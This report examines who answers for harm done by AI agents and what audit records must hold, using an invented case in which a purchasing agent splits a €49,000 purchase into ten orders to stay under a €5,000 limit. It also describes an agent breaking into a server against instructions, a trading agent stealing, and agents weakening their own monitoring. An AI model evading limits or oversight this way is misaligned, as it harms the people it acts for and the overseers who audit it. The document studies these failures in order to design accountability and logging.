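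| Person | What they could see | What they could stop | What they could fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The request they typed, and any orders the software displayed | The task they had started | Requesting parts they knew would cost more than €5,000 |
| Operations manager, the agent owner | The agent's settings and past orders | The agent itself | Leaving out a check on combined orders |
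| Head of procurement | The job and limits she gave the agent | Its authority to buy | Letting it buy with no limit on the total |
| IT engineer | The account's access | The account | Opening wider access than anyone had asked for |
| Board | Reports from managers | Any use of agents | Giving the agent owner too little time or power |

If Halden wants one named person to answer for the agent, the operations manager is the best candidate. The manager's job includes setting the agent's purpose and limits, so the manager could have noticed that a limit of €5,000 per order allows ten orders of €4,900. The manager would answer for the lack of a combined limit, but not for failing to catch ten orders that may have gone out within seconds. If the manager had asked for a combined limit and the head of procurement had refused, the head of procurement would be largely at fault.

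Whether the buyer is to blame depends on what they asked for and what they knew about it. A buyer who typed "order the parts for the pump overhaul", knowing that the parts would cost about €49,000, should have taken the purchase to the head of procurement. But if the request looked like a routine delivery, the buyer had no reason to suspect anything. Starting the agent contributes too little to justify blaming the buyer for the whole purchase.

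The engineer has the weakest connection. Halden could reasonably ask why the account had so much access, but the orders were small enough that a much narrower account would also have allowed them. Naming the engineer would confuse being able to place the orders with being authorised to place them.

Responsibility could shift again after the orders went out. If an alert reached the operations manager an hour later, while the supplier would still have accepted a cancellation, ignoring it would be the manager's own failure and might help to bind Halden to the orders by ratification. If the alert went to a mailbox that nobody was assigned to read, whoever set it up that way should be asked about it.

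If Halden required a person to approve every order, half an hour a day would be enough for about 54 orders, at the 33 seconds people needed with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study. If the agent placed 500, the approver would end up clicking without looking. Software can instead add up the orders for the same job or supplier and send only the suspicious ones to a person, along with the total. The approver could then fairly answer for the decision, because the screen would show a single purchase of €49,000.

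Halden can check whether this works by occasionally planting a split purchase in a test copy of the system without telling the approver when. If the approver misses most of them, the company needs a better screen, fewer requests or someone with more time. Until it fixes the problem, the operations manager who knows the results is more responsible than the approver who missed the orders.

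## Dividing responsibility between several organisations

Halden can plant a test purchase to see whether its own approver notices, but it can't test the agent that chose its supplier this way. That agent belongs to the outside sourcing firm, and nobody at Halden can read its settings or switch it off. So the operations manager can fairly answer for Halden's purchasing agent, but hardly for the sourcing firm's.

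At least five organisations were involved in the ten orders. A model provider trained the language model. An agent vendor built the purchasing product on that model and supplied it to Halden, the deployer. The sourcing firm ran its own agent, and the supplier was the counterparty, the other side of the deal.

### Paying the victim and sharing the loss

When several organisations contribute to a harm, who must pay the injured party is a separate question from how the organisations later share the cost. Suppose a haulage firm's AI agent deletes a customer's stock records, which costs the customer €100,000. A court finds the firm 30% to blame and the vendor that built the agent 70%.

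In many legal systems, each responsible organisation is liable to the customer for the whole loss. The customer can collect the full €100,000 from the haulage firm, which can then bring a claim for contribution to recover €70,000 from the vendor. If the vendor is bankrupt, the haulage firm bears the whole loss. Where the law makes each party liable only for its own share, the customer can collect just €30,000 from the haulage firm and loses the rest if the vendor can't pay.

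The haulage firm and the vendor can agree how to share losses, but the customer did not sign their contract. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (May 2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it or have obligations under it. A clause that puts all responsibility on the haulage firm therefore doesn't stop the customer from suing the vendor for negligence. The clause may make the claim harder, though, if a court takes it as a sign that the vendor never assumed responsibility.

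### The break-in at cloud provider Z

The paper works through the invented case of Alice, the woman whose agent broke into a server while she slept. Company Y supplied the agent under terms stating that its actions may sometimes be unexpected and that users remain responsible for them. The server belonged to cloud provider Z, which lost money because the break-in prolonged its outage. Some people whose documents leaked became victims of identity theft.

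IMDA's working group had more than 20 members from government, universities, law firms and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. It asked what each party controlled and could reasonably have done.

| Party | What it controlled | Reasonable precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and built-in limits | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclose known gaps |
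| Provider of the browser tool | How the tool carries out clicks and typing | Possibly block websites known to be harmful |
| Company Y | The design of the assistant | Test whether it follows instructions; offer approval features; disclose remaining risks |
| Alice | Her instructions | Tell it to ask before sensitive actions, as she had; watch it, within reason |
| Cloud provider Z | Its own security | Keep up industry-standard defences, as it had |

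A negligence claim by Z would face several obstacles. Y had no close relationship with Z, so a duty to protect Z might amount to a duty to protect everyone. Z would also have to show that this type of harm was foreseeable, but not that the way it happened was. The group gave the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it could foresee that the agent might cause financial losses.

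Members disagreed about how far this reasoning goes. One view was that hacking a server is far beyond what one expects from a personal assistant that books restaurants. Another was that anyone who builds or uses an agent has accepted the risk, because everybody knows agents behave unpredictably. The break-in at Hugging Face, two months after the paper, makes the first view much harder for a model developer to defend, but it matters less for Alice, who had told the agent to ask her.

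The agent wrote in its reasoning that it should ask first, so better instructions from Alice would probably have made no difference. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what led to its action, so a court couldn't rely on it entirely.

The group accepted that the break-in could have happened even if every party had taken reasonable care, in which case Z would recover nothing for negligence. It considered a form of strict liability under which the model developer, Y and the deployer would all be liable to Z from the start and would settle their shares afterwards. It also considered making one of them pay first and recover from the others. Some members feared that open-ended liability would drive firms out of the market, and that a firm that had tested its agent carefully would be no better off than one that had not. Others answered that the careful firm had also chosen to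 release something unpredictable. Limiting the amount of liability, or how many steps removed from the agent a loss can be, would make firms less likely to leave the market. The group made no recommendation.

Alice is a private user, and the group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user". If her employer had given her the assistant to book training courses, the employer would be the deployer. A company can restrict the assistant's access, test it and have someone monitor it at midnight, so a court could reasonably expect more from the company than from Alice.

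### When the vendor is the employer's agent

An American lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, seeks to hold a vendor responsible in a different way, by treating it as its customers' legal agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

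Federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act defines "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Mobley argues that companies made Workday their agent by handing it part of their hiring. Workday is a company that can make agreements and pay damages, so the objections to treating software as a legal agent don't apply. Agency law normally makes a principal liable for what its agent does, but Mobley's theory would make the agent directly liable to the applicant, without releasing the employers.

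In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. Disparate impact means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whatever anyone intended. On the facts Mobley alleged, Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the Employee Relations Law Journal, explains that she contrasted this software with spreadsheet and email programs, whose makers are not agents because employers have delegated no responsibility to them.

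A legal agent must be under its principal's control. Chang argues that an employer has this control even though it can't see how Workday's software scores people, because it can still switch features off, change settings, overrule a result or end the contract. Chang adds that a right to control counts even if the employer seldom uses it. This reading of agency law is reasonable but awkward for employers, because one that could have switched the scoring off will struggle to argue that Workday was solely responsible for it.

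In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants to sue together over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In June 2026 she ruled that Workday could also be liable under California law, because it had allegedly taken part in unlawful conduct from its headquarters there, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In September the applicants asked her to let them sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. Their main argument, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, is that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so one trial can settle whether it discriminates.

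Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and also asked Lin to break up the age group. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. It adds that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that the disputed features ever scored them. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated.

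In its most interesting argument, Workday points out that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications end that way, so the comparison can't show whether the features changed how often applicants were rejected or ignored, or which applicants were. The argument about judging job by job is stronger. If Lin accepts it, the same product could make Workday an agent of one customer and only a supplier to another, depending on the settings each chose. Few rejected applicants could afford to prove on their own which role Workday had played.

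### What providers' terms leave with the customer

Mobley's theory moves responsibility towards the vendor, but AI companies' standard contracts mostly move it towards the customer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, Anthropic "is not responsible for" features from other companies that business customers use through its service. A version of OpenAI's services agreement makes a customer "responsible and liable for all acts and omissions of its Affiliates", meaning other companies in its group that use the account. Customer terms from xAI make the customer responsible for "any and all actions taken by Customer or its Permitted Users" in its accounts. The drafters presumably had people in mind, but on the tool route an agent working in a permitted user's account would probably count as that user's action.

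Some newer terms mention agents directly. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, OpenAI changed its terms on 30 September 2026 for users who deploy autonomous agents. These users must give clear instructions, set limits and monitor their agents, and they are liable for the transactions the agents make for them.

These contracts also limit how much a customer can recover. According to the machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a business can recover no more than it paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months. A company that pays €200 a month could therefore recover at most €2,400, even if the service's failure cost it €49,000. The cap is lower for shops that send OpenAI their product lists, as OpenAI's total liability under its *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* "will not exceed $1,000".

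An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic's business customers indemnify it against outsiders' claims connected with their use of the service. Anthropic indemnifies them in return, but ConductAtlas' *IP Indemnification by Anthropic* describes that indemnity as covering intellectual-property lawsuits over authorised use. If a customer's agent puts a protected photograph in a brochure, Anthropic may pay for the defence. If the agent breaks into a server or pays a fraudster, this indemnity doesn't apply.

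There are limits to what such terms can achieve. Many countries restrict unfair disclaimers, and a bank that spends millions can negotiate better conditions than a pump manufacturer. IMDA's group worried that if every company in the chain disclaims responsibility, the burden ends up with whoever has the least power to refuse it. Halden may not have a contract with the model provider. It would then have to claim against its agent vendor, and the vendor's own claim against the model provider would be subject to the provider's limit on liability.

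### The Product Liability Directive and business users

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive overrides contracts of this kind, but only for claims by individuals. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for harm from defects, and under Article 15 they cannot use a contract to limit their liability to the injured person.

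Article 5 gives natural persons the right to compensation. Article 6 covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally. The usual reason for the restriction is that businesses are better able than consumers to negotiate with manufacturers and insure against losses. That reason is weak for a small firm that has to accept a large AI company's standard terms.

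Suppose an AI-controlled robot in Halden's warehouse malfunctions, breaks a worker's arm and crushes a pallet of pumps. The worker can claim against the robot's manufacturer under the directive, but Halden can't claim for the pumps. Halden also can't claim for money its purchasing agent wasted, because Article 6 doesn't cover purely financial losses, even for consumers.

Halden could also be the defendant. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, so a company that builds its own agent is liable if a defect injures somebody. If Halden sold pumps with a defective AI controller from another firm, Articles 8 and 12 would make each company liable to an injured customer for the full amount. Article 14 lets whichever company pays claim against the other. Article 12 makes an exception when a very small software firm supplied the defective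 component and the manufacturer agreed in their contract not to claim against it.

A business user has to rely on its contracts and national negligence law to recover its own losses. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier for both businesses and individuals to prove fault involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Duties along the AI Act's supply chain

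The AI Act sets duties for each party in the supply chain but does not give a harmed company a right to compensation. It relies mainly on requiring parties to share information. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build AI systems on them documentation of the models' abilities and limits. Many open-source models are exempt from this requirement.

The postponed rules for high-risk systems go further by requiring the provider to give deployers instructions for use (Article 13) and requiring deployers to follow them, monitor the system and report serious risks (Article 26). Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider and the firms that supply its tools and components, so that the provider gets the information and technical access it needs.

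Article 25 can also change a company's role. If Halden used its purchasing agent to rank job applicants, a high-risk purpose the vendor never intended, Halden would become the provider and take on the provider's much heavier duties. The vendor would have to cooperate by supplying information, unless it had clearly stated that the product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

As long as the agent only buys parts, these duties barely affect Halden. The model provider's documentation goes to the agent vendor, and Article 53 doesn't oblige the vendor to pass it on, so Halden has to ask for it in the contract. The Act also barely covers the relationship between Halden and the sourcing firm. Each is the deployer of its own agent, and the duties apply between the supplier and the user of one system, not between two users whose agents deal with each other.

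### What moves out of a deployer's reach

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute classify agent systems into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share. The table shows what each tier means for a deployer.

| Tier | Example | What the deployer can do alone | What is out of its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | An insurer's internal claims agents | Change, restrict or stop any agent | The training of a model it obtained from a provider |
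| Federated governance: several organisations agree on shared rules | Many firms' agents in one online marketplace | Control its own agents, or leave | Other members' agents, their incentives, and changes to the rules |
| Open environment: no central authority | An agent that deals with unknown sellers on the internet | Limit what its own agent does and where | Who stands behind the other agents, and failures that spread through large numbers of them |

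The same software can fall into different tiers depending on how the company uses it. Halden's agent would be in an open environment if it searched the web for sellers. If Halden let it buy only from suppliers in a marketplace with agreed rules, it would be under federated governance, and Halden could have a dishonest seller expelled if the rules allowed it.

Halden's contract with the sourcing firm is a small set of shared rules. If the contract sets out how the firm's agent must check suppliers and lets Halden inspect the results, Halden has some of the control it would have over its own agent. If the contract doesn't mention agents, Halden is barely better off than it would be with a stranger.

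The framework helps a company see which protections it can't build alone and who could act on each risk. Reid and colleagues leave out cases in which a person behind an agent breaks the agreed rules. This limit matters for Halden because a fraudulent supplier breaks those rules.

### Liability firebreaks

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by three Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a way to stop responsibility from fading as a task passes along a chain of agents. Agents have a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they carry out without question. When a request passes through several agents, each may find it harmless, and a misunderstanding at the start can reach the end unnoticed.

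A liability firebreak is a point in the chain, agreed in advance, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain, without passing it on, or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. In practice, the firm that runs the agent has to accept the liability. The researchers want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database, than for drafting an email.

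A firebreak between Halden and the sourcing firm could require the firm to guarantee any supplier its agent chooses. The guarantee would also cover checks handed to other companies' agents. Alternatively, the agent could send the supplier's name to Halden and wait for approval. If a supplier then proves worthless, Halden knows whom to claim against and doesn't have to find out which agent made the mistake.

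Such a guarantee costs money to provide. Suppose the sourcing firm charges €500 to find a supplier, and one supplier in 200 is a fraud that would cost Halden €49,000. On average the guarantee costs the firm €245 per search, almost half its fee, so it will charge more or check suppliers more carefully. It would also have to monitor the agents further down the chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* acknowledges that for high-consequence tasks, the cost of monitoring and assurance can make a human cheaper than an AI agent.

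An agent that often stops to ask will also delay the work and send approvers so many requests that they stop reading them, so a firebreak in the wrong place could add a signature without making the review any more careful. The guarantee is also worth only what the firm behind it can pay. A sourcing firm with €20,000 in the bank can still promise to cover €49,000, so Halden would need proof of insurance.

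### A fraudulent supplier

Suppose the supplier in the Halden case was a fraud that took €49,000 in advance for the ten orders and delivered nothing. Halden is now the injured party. The fraudster owes it the money but has disappeared, and the bank may be able to stop only the most recent payments.

Halden's obvious next claim is against the sourcing firm. The firm's agent chose the supplier in the course of its business, so on the tool route the choice was the firm's own. If the firm guaranteed that suppliers were genuine, it is liable however careful it was. If it promised only reasonable care, Halden has to show that a careful firm would have checked more. That would be easy if the supplier's website was two weeks old and no business register listed it, but hard if the fraudster had convincingly copied a real manufacturer's identity. A verifiable LEI could expose a copied identity, but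 not a registered company that never meant to deliver.

Halden has no contract with the vendor of the sourcing firm's agent or the provider of the agent's model. Its loss is purely financial, and courts in many countries are reluctant to hold a company liable in negligence for such losses when it has no contract with the claimant. Halden would therefore claim against the sourcing firm, which could claim against its vendor, which could claim against the model provider. Each contract would set its own limit on liability.

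Halden's own conduct also matters, because its agent paid a new supplier in advance and split the purchase, which kept it from the head of procurement. If she would have asked for references or insisted on paying after delivery, the split helped to cause the loss. If she would have approved the purchase without question, the split broke Halden's rules but made no difference to the fraud. The agent vendor would share the blame if Halden had switched on a setting that required payment after delivery and the software had ignored it.

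If a court puts 70% of the blame on the sourcing firm and 30% on Halden, the firm's share is €34,300. But if their contract validly limits the firm's liability to a year's fees of €6,000, Halden recovers only that amount and bears the other €43,000. To recover even the €6,000, Halden would need the firm's record of why its agent chose this supplier, and the contract should have given Halden the right to see it.

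### Three ways to place the loss

Lawmakers could require the deployer to pay for a loss, require payment from the party that could best have prevented it, or leave the matter to contracts. Each option has a different effect on an injured outsider and on the fraud at Halden.

| Rule | An outsider whom an agent harms | The fraud at Halden |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer pays | Claims against the organisation that used the agent | Unclear, because the sourcing firm deployed the agent that chose and Halden the agent that paid |
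| The party best able to prevent the loss pays | Has to find out how the harm happened | The sourcing firm for poor checks, Halden for paying in advance |
| Contracts decide | Has no contract to rely on | Halden bears €43,000 |

Making the deployer pay for harm helps outsiders because they can usually find out whose agent harmed them, even if they never learn who trained its model. The deployer also chose to use the agent, benefits from it and can insure against the risk. But a deployer can't retrain the model, so if no one else had to pay, the developers who can fix the worst defects would have little reason to do so.

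The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This addresses the deployer's lack of control, and it resembles how IMDA's group would divide liability, by each party's control over the system. But it is hard to identify who could have avoided the accident most cheaply. In the fraud, it was probably Halden, since paying after delivery costs almost nothing. However, Halden had hired the sourcing firm to find reliable suppliers, and a rule that ignored this would give the firm little reason to check them.

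Contracts work well when both sides understand the risk and can bargain over it. That was true of Halden and the sourcing firm, but not of Halden and a leading model provider, and a liability limit of twelve months' fees gives the provider little financial reason to prevent a customer's large loss. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) use a mathematical model of agents that operate users' accounts on online platforms to show that a provider invests too little in safety when some of the harm falls on others. They propose protecting an agent's access to a platform only if the agent meets verifiable standards, such as clear authorisation and auditable records. Their simulations can't show how large the effect is because they use illustrative numbers.

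The best arrangement seems to combine the three. The deployer should pay the injured outsider first and then recover from whoever in the chain could have prevented the harm, and businesses should be able to change those shares by contract. But outsiders should be able to sue the vendor directly when it helped make the decision, as Mobley is trying to do. And a provider's standard terms should not protect it from the cost of a defect that it knew about, did not disclose and was the only one able to repair.

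This would still be hard on small deployers. A bakery that uses a ready-made ordering agent would have to pay first and then try to recover the money from a vendor that may be in another country. Insurance would help if insurers covered agents at a price a bakery could afford. Otherwise, a vendor that sells to small businesses is better placed than they are to insure against the product's failures, because it can spread the cost over all its customers.

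## What an audit must record

Halden cannot recover even €6,000 from the sourcing firm without the firm's record of why its agent chose a fraudulent supplier. Halden also needs records for disputes with its own staff. The operations manager may claim to have asked for a combined limit, and the buyer may claim that the request looked routine. The directors can check these claims only if someone stored the request and the agent's settings at the time.

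In an audit, someone who took no part in the events examines that evidence. Most software logs list what a program did and when, because engineers keep them to find faults. An auditor at Halden also has to find out whether anyone with the authority to approve the ten orders did so.

### Who caused it and who authorised it

Reid and colleagues separate causal attribution, which means finding the agent that caused an outcome, from principal attribution, which means finding who authorised that agent's action. Suppose a hotel's pricing agent misreads an exchange rate, and the booking agent then sells fifty rooms at a tenth of their price. Causal attribution leads to the pricing agent, while principal attribution leads to whoever let that agent set prices without a minimum, perhaps the revenue manager.

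Causal attribution can fail because parts of the record are missing, because the decisive step is hard to find in a complete record, or because many reasonable actions combined to do the harm and none was decisive. Better records help in the first two cases. In the third, Reid and colleagues think the harm can only be attributed to all the participating agents together. Missing parts are a particular risk when several agents share a decision because, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out, no single log then captures all of it.

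Principal attribution fails for more ordinary reasons:

- Several agents or people share one account. If Halden's purchasing agent, its stock-control agent and two engineers all log in as "procurement service", every order appears under that name.
- One agent serves many people, and nobody records whom it was serving. An auditor can then identify the agent but not the buyer who asked for the parts.
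- Nothing links the agent to a responsible person. The agent may have its own account and a full history, while the only person who knew its owner was an engineer who has left.

Reid and colleagues think existing identity standards can close all three gaps. That seems right for accounts and identifiers. Halden can give each agent its own account and each running copy its own identifier, store the requester's name with each task, and keep a list of owners.

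Even a perfect identity system can trace an order only to buyer 17 and the operations manager. It often doesn't hold the mandates and spending limits that show whether either of them was authorised to approve it.

### Four kinds of record

The draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz is mainly a design for audits of this kind. It proposes four types of record.

| Record | What it captures | Example at Halden |
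|---|---|---|
| Interaction record | Requests, answers, approvals and refusals | The buyer's typed request for parts |
| Action record | What happened at the point where an action took effect | An order for €4,900 that reached the supplier |
| Delegation record | Who gave authority to whom, and within which limits | The head of procurement's grant to the agent |
| Authorisation transition record | A change in what an agent may do, with its cause and the person responsible | A cut in the agent's limit from €5,000 to €3,000 |

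All records that stem from one request share an identifier, and each points to the event that led to it. An auditor can therefore start from an order and work back to the request. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's agent. Without linked records, the user can't tell which agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

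An audit needs transition records because permissions can change while an agent is working. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes a deal above the new one. An auditor who saw only the current limit might conclude that the agent had ignored it from the beginning. A transition record would show when the limit fell and help the auditor see that the agent had not checked it again.

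In this design, each party records its own behaviour, and a separate auditing service collects and signs the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz want this service to be independent because an agent's records of itself can be useful but can't prove anything to an outsider who distrusts the agent. The service also registers the records with a transparency log, a list to which entries can only be added. Once the log issues a receipt for an entry, the company can no longer deny that the record existed or show different versions to different auditors.

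A record can also include an attestation, which is signed evidence about the system that produced the record, such as which software was running. Attestation helps show that a record is genuine, and the transparency log helps show that it existed at a certain time, but neither shows that the record is correct.

### What a company has to add

Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample action record identifies the agent, the user it acts for, the action and its target. It also includes the chain from user to agent and the permission's scope and expiry time. Filled in for Halden, the record would show that purchasing agent 3, acting for buyer 17, placed an order under a permission to place orders, but not whether Halden allowed the purchase.

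Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, gives a general test for whether a record can settle a yes-or-no question about particular events, such as whether authority was valid when an agent used it. An auditor can answer such a question from a record only if the record classifies the events in the terms the law uses and includes the relation on which the answer depends. For authority, the record has to connect the action to a grant that covered it and that nobody had revoked by then, so a log that only marks the action "permitted" is not enough.

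Other proposed lists of fields have the same weakness. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the kind of action, its outcome and a trust level, but none of these identifies who granted the authority. The facts missing for an organisation depend on how it differs from a lone user.

The record has to identify the legal entity the agent acted for, because two companies in a group may share a purchasing system and the supplier can only bill one of them. It also has to show the source of the internal authority, which may be a board resolution and the mandate issued under it, because the user's login proves neither.

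People change posts, so the record needs both the authorising role and the name of the person who held it at the time. Suppose Halden's head of procurement leaves in June, and in September an auditor looks into an order from March. If the record contains only the role, the auditor will find her successor in the staff directory. If it contains only her name, the auditor may not learn that she authorised the order as head of procurement.

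A company also splits the work a traveller does alone between several people, so the record should name separately who invoked the agent and who approved the action. It should also show when no approval was needed, because a blank field could mean that someone skipped a required one. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) reports that a security standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, requires audit logs of critical actions to include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome.

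Reece wants each approval tied to one particular action and says a system must accept it only once. Otherwise, if Halden's software matched approvals only by supplier and amount, one approval for €4,900 could let through all ten orders. Under Reece's rule, the log would show that the system accepted the approval for the first order and refused it for the second because it had already been used.

An audit must also record the agent's version and the limits in force when it acted. The version should cover the model, instructions and settings, since changing any of them can change what the agent does. The record should copy the limits themselves rather than link to the company's policy, which may change before the auditor reads it.

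### One of the ten orders

Suppose the ten orders were all for one pump overhaul. A record of the sixth could look like this:

```
ORDER 6
time:               14 September 2026, 10:02:31
legal entity:       Halden Pumps
agent:              purchasing agent 3, run 8812
agent version:      model of 2 June 2026, settings version 14
agent owner:        operations manager (employee 131)
invoker:            buyer 17, typed request R-2207
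action:             order of pump seals, €4,900, supplier S-58
purchase:           pump overhaul, job J-311
authority used:     buyer's: purchases up to €5,000, no splitting
agent's own limit:  machine parts, €5,000 per order, no splitting
source:             procurement mandate 7, board resolution 2025-11
role holder:        head of procurement (employee 204),
                    in post since 1 February 2024
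supplier chosen by: sourcing firm's agent, reference Q-940
approver:           none; no rule required one
order check:        €4,900 against €5,000, passed
purchase check:     none; orders 1 to 6 total €29,400
```

With this record, a director could see whose authority the agent was using, which limits applied and who had set them. The last two lines show that the order passed Halden's only check even though the purchase had already reached almost six times the buyer's limit.

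The agent should write as little of the audit record as possible. Halden's login service records which buyer made the request, the personnel system records who was head of procurement, and the supplier can confirm the order it received. If the agent recorded who invoked it, a malicious message could trick it into naming the head of procurement, and the order would then appear to be within the invoker's limit.

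### Ten orders that each pass

Whether an audit detects the split depends on how it groups the orders. Each order is for €4,900, less than €5,000, so a check of single orders passes all ten. If the agent had started ten sub-agents and each had placed one order, a check of each sub-agent's total spending would also have passed them all.

The limit belongs to the person whose authority the agent is using, and it applies to a whole purchase. A check therefore has to add up the orders in the same way. For a holder of authority *h* and a purchase *q*, let *T*(*h*, *q*) be the total of all orders that any agent places under *h*'s authority for *q*, and let *L*(*h*) be the holder's limit. The rule is

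*T*(*h*, *q*) ≤ *L*(*h*)

Buyer 17's purchase for the pump overhaul totals *T* = 10 × €4,900 = €49,000, which is €44,000 over the limit of *L* = €5,000.

| How the check groups the orders | Highest total | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By order | €4,900 | €5,000 | All ten pass |
| By sub-agent, with one order each | €4,900 | €5,000 | All ten pass |
| By holder of authority and purchase | €49,000 | €5,000 | Fails |

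If Halden ran this check before each order, it would stop the agent after the first. The second order would bring the total to €9,800, and the software could send the whole purchase to the head of procurement.

The check needs a reliable way to tell which orders belong together, because the simpler method of adding up everything a buyer spends in a week would raise false alarms. A buyer who orders gloves for €2,100, paint for €1,900 and filters for €1,700 has spent €5,700 without breaking any rule, as long as the three needs are unrelated. Each order should carry a purchase number that comes from something the agent doesn't control, such as the job in the factory's maintenance plan. If the agent could number the purchases itself, it could give each order a new number. With an independent number, the check would also catch a purchase split between several suppliers, or a buyer who types ten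 separate requests.

The rule would still miss a purchase split between buyers. If ten buyers each had the agent place one €4,900 order for the overhaul, every buyer's total would pass. Halden should therefore also add up all the orders for each purchase, regardless of whose authority the agent used, and check that one person with a high enough limit approved the total, which here is €49,000.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a more general version, in which rules apply to the whole sequence of an agent's past actions, including people's decisions to approve or reject its proposals. For Halden, that sequence would have to include the agent's sub-agents and the other buyers' requests.

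Spending is easier to audit than the flow of information because amounts can be added. Janssen describes a company with one agent that may read confidential documents about a deal and another that may send messages to a trading desk. Each is allowed to do its job, but the company breaks the rules if information from the documents reaches the traders. No total would reveal this, so the log would have to record where the content of each message came from. Even that fails if an agent's summary has removed every trace of the source.

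### Evidence a company keeps about itself

Halden has reasons to want some of these records to be different. In a dispute with the supplier over whether Halden should have expected the split, settings version 14 is evidence against the company. Inside Halden, the operations manager might have to answer for the missing purchase check and may also manage the log. Records can also be lost without any dishonesty, since an engineer may set the log to delete entries after thirty days to save storage, and nobody will object until there is a dispute.

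Sharif proposes linking the records with hashes, which gives partial protection against tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a record, and it changes if anyone alters the record. Each record includes the fingerprint of the one before, so altering order 6 would create a mismatch at order 7. But a company that holds the whole log can alter order 6 and then recalculate every later fingerprint. The links protect outsiders only if one of them already holds a later fingerprint. They also don't help detect an order that nobody recorded.

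Halden could guard against alteration by sending every record to an independent firm as soon as it is made. But Halden would still choose what to send, and would have to let the firm see its prices and its employees' activity. Halden would also be paying the firm, which can undermine the firm's independence. In 2001, employees of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded large numbers of documents about Enron, the failing energy company whose accounts the firm audited.

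Sending only the fingerprints to a transparency log is cheaper and exposes much less. If a dispute arises, Halden can produce the records, and anyone can check whether they match the fingerprints from September. Halden therefore cannot change the records undetected, but it could still have entered something false in the first place.

The other party's records are harder to manipulate. The supplier has its own copies of the ten orders, and the bank has the payments. A supplier that wants its €49,000 has no reason to help Halden hide the split, so if both sets of records agree, they are probably right. Kühlewind and Birkholz rely on this kind of confirmation because they don't trust the agent or fully trust the store that holds its records. However, the supplier doesn't know which buyer started the agent or what the board had decided. The draft also doesn't solve the problem of a service that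 refuses to record what happened, or of collusion among everyone involved, and a fraudulent supplier may do either.

Separation of duties means that the people and agents whose conduct a log records can't change it. Halden's finance department could run the log, the IT engineer could need a second person's consent to delete anything, and the agent could have no access to the logging settings. The last precaution matters because OpenAI's own agents weakened its monitoring, as the company disclosed. Separation costs little in a firm of Halden's size, but everyone involved still works for the same directors. A bakery with four employees may have nobody to run a separate log.

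For a company that buys machine parts, separate duties, fingerprints held by an outsider and order confirmations from suppliers are probably enough. Together they make it hard for one employee to alter the evidence, or for the company to alter it later. Full outside custody makes more sense for a bank whose agents move customers' money, because the losses are larger and the directors may be under suspicion.

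Bucci and Lu add that a record's value as evidence also depends on how an organisation creates, protects and keeps it. Halden will be more convincing if it can show that it keeps the same records for every order, including those that went well.

### Logging under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has logging rules, but they specify little of what an audit must record. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and major changes to the system, and that help the provider and deployer monitor it. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where logs must identify the people who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, such as an agent that ranks job applicants, it doesn't expressly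 require a record of who started the agent or under whose authority.

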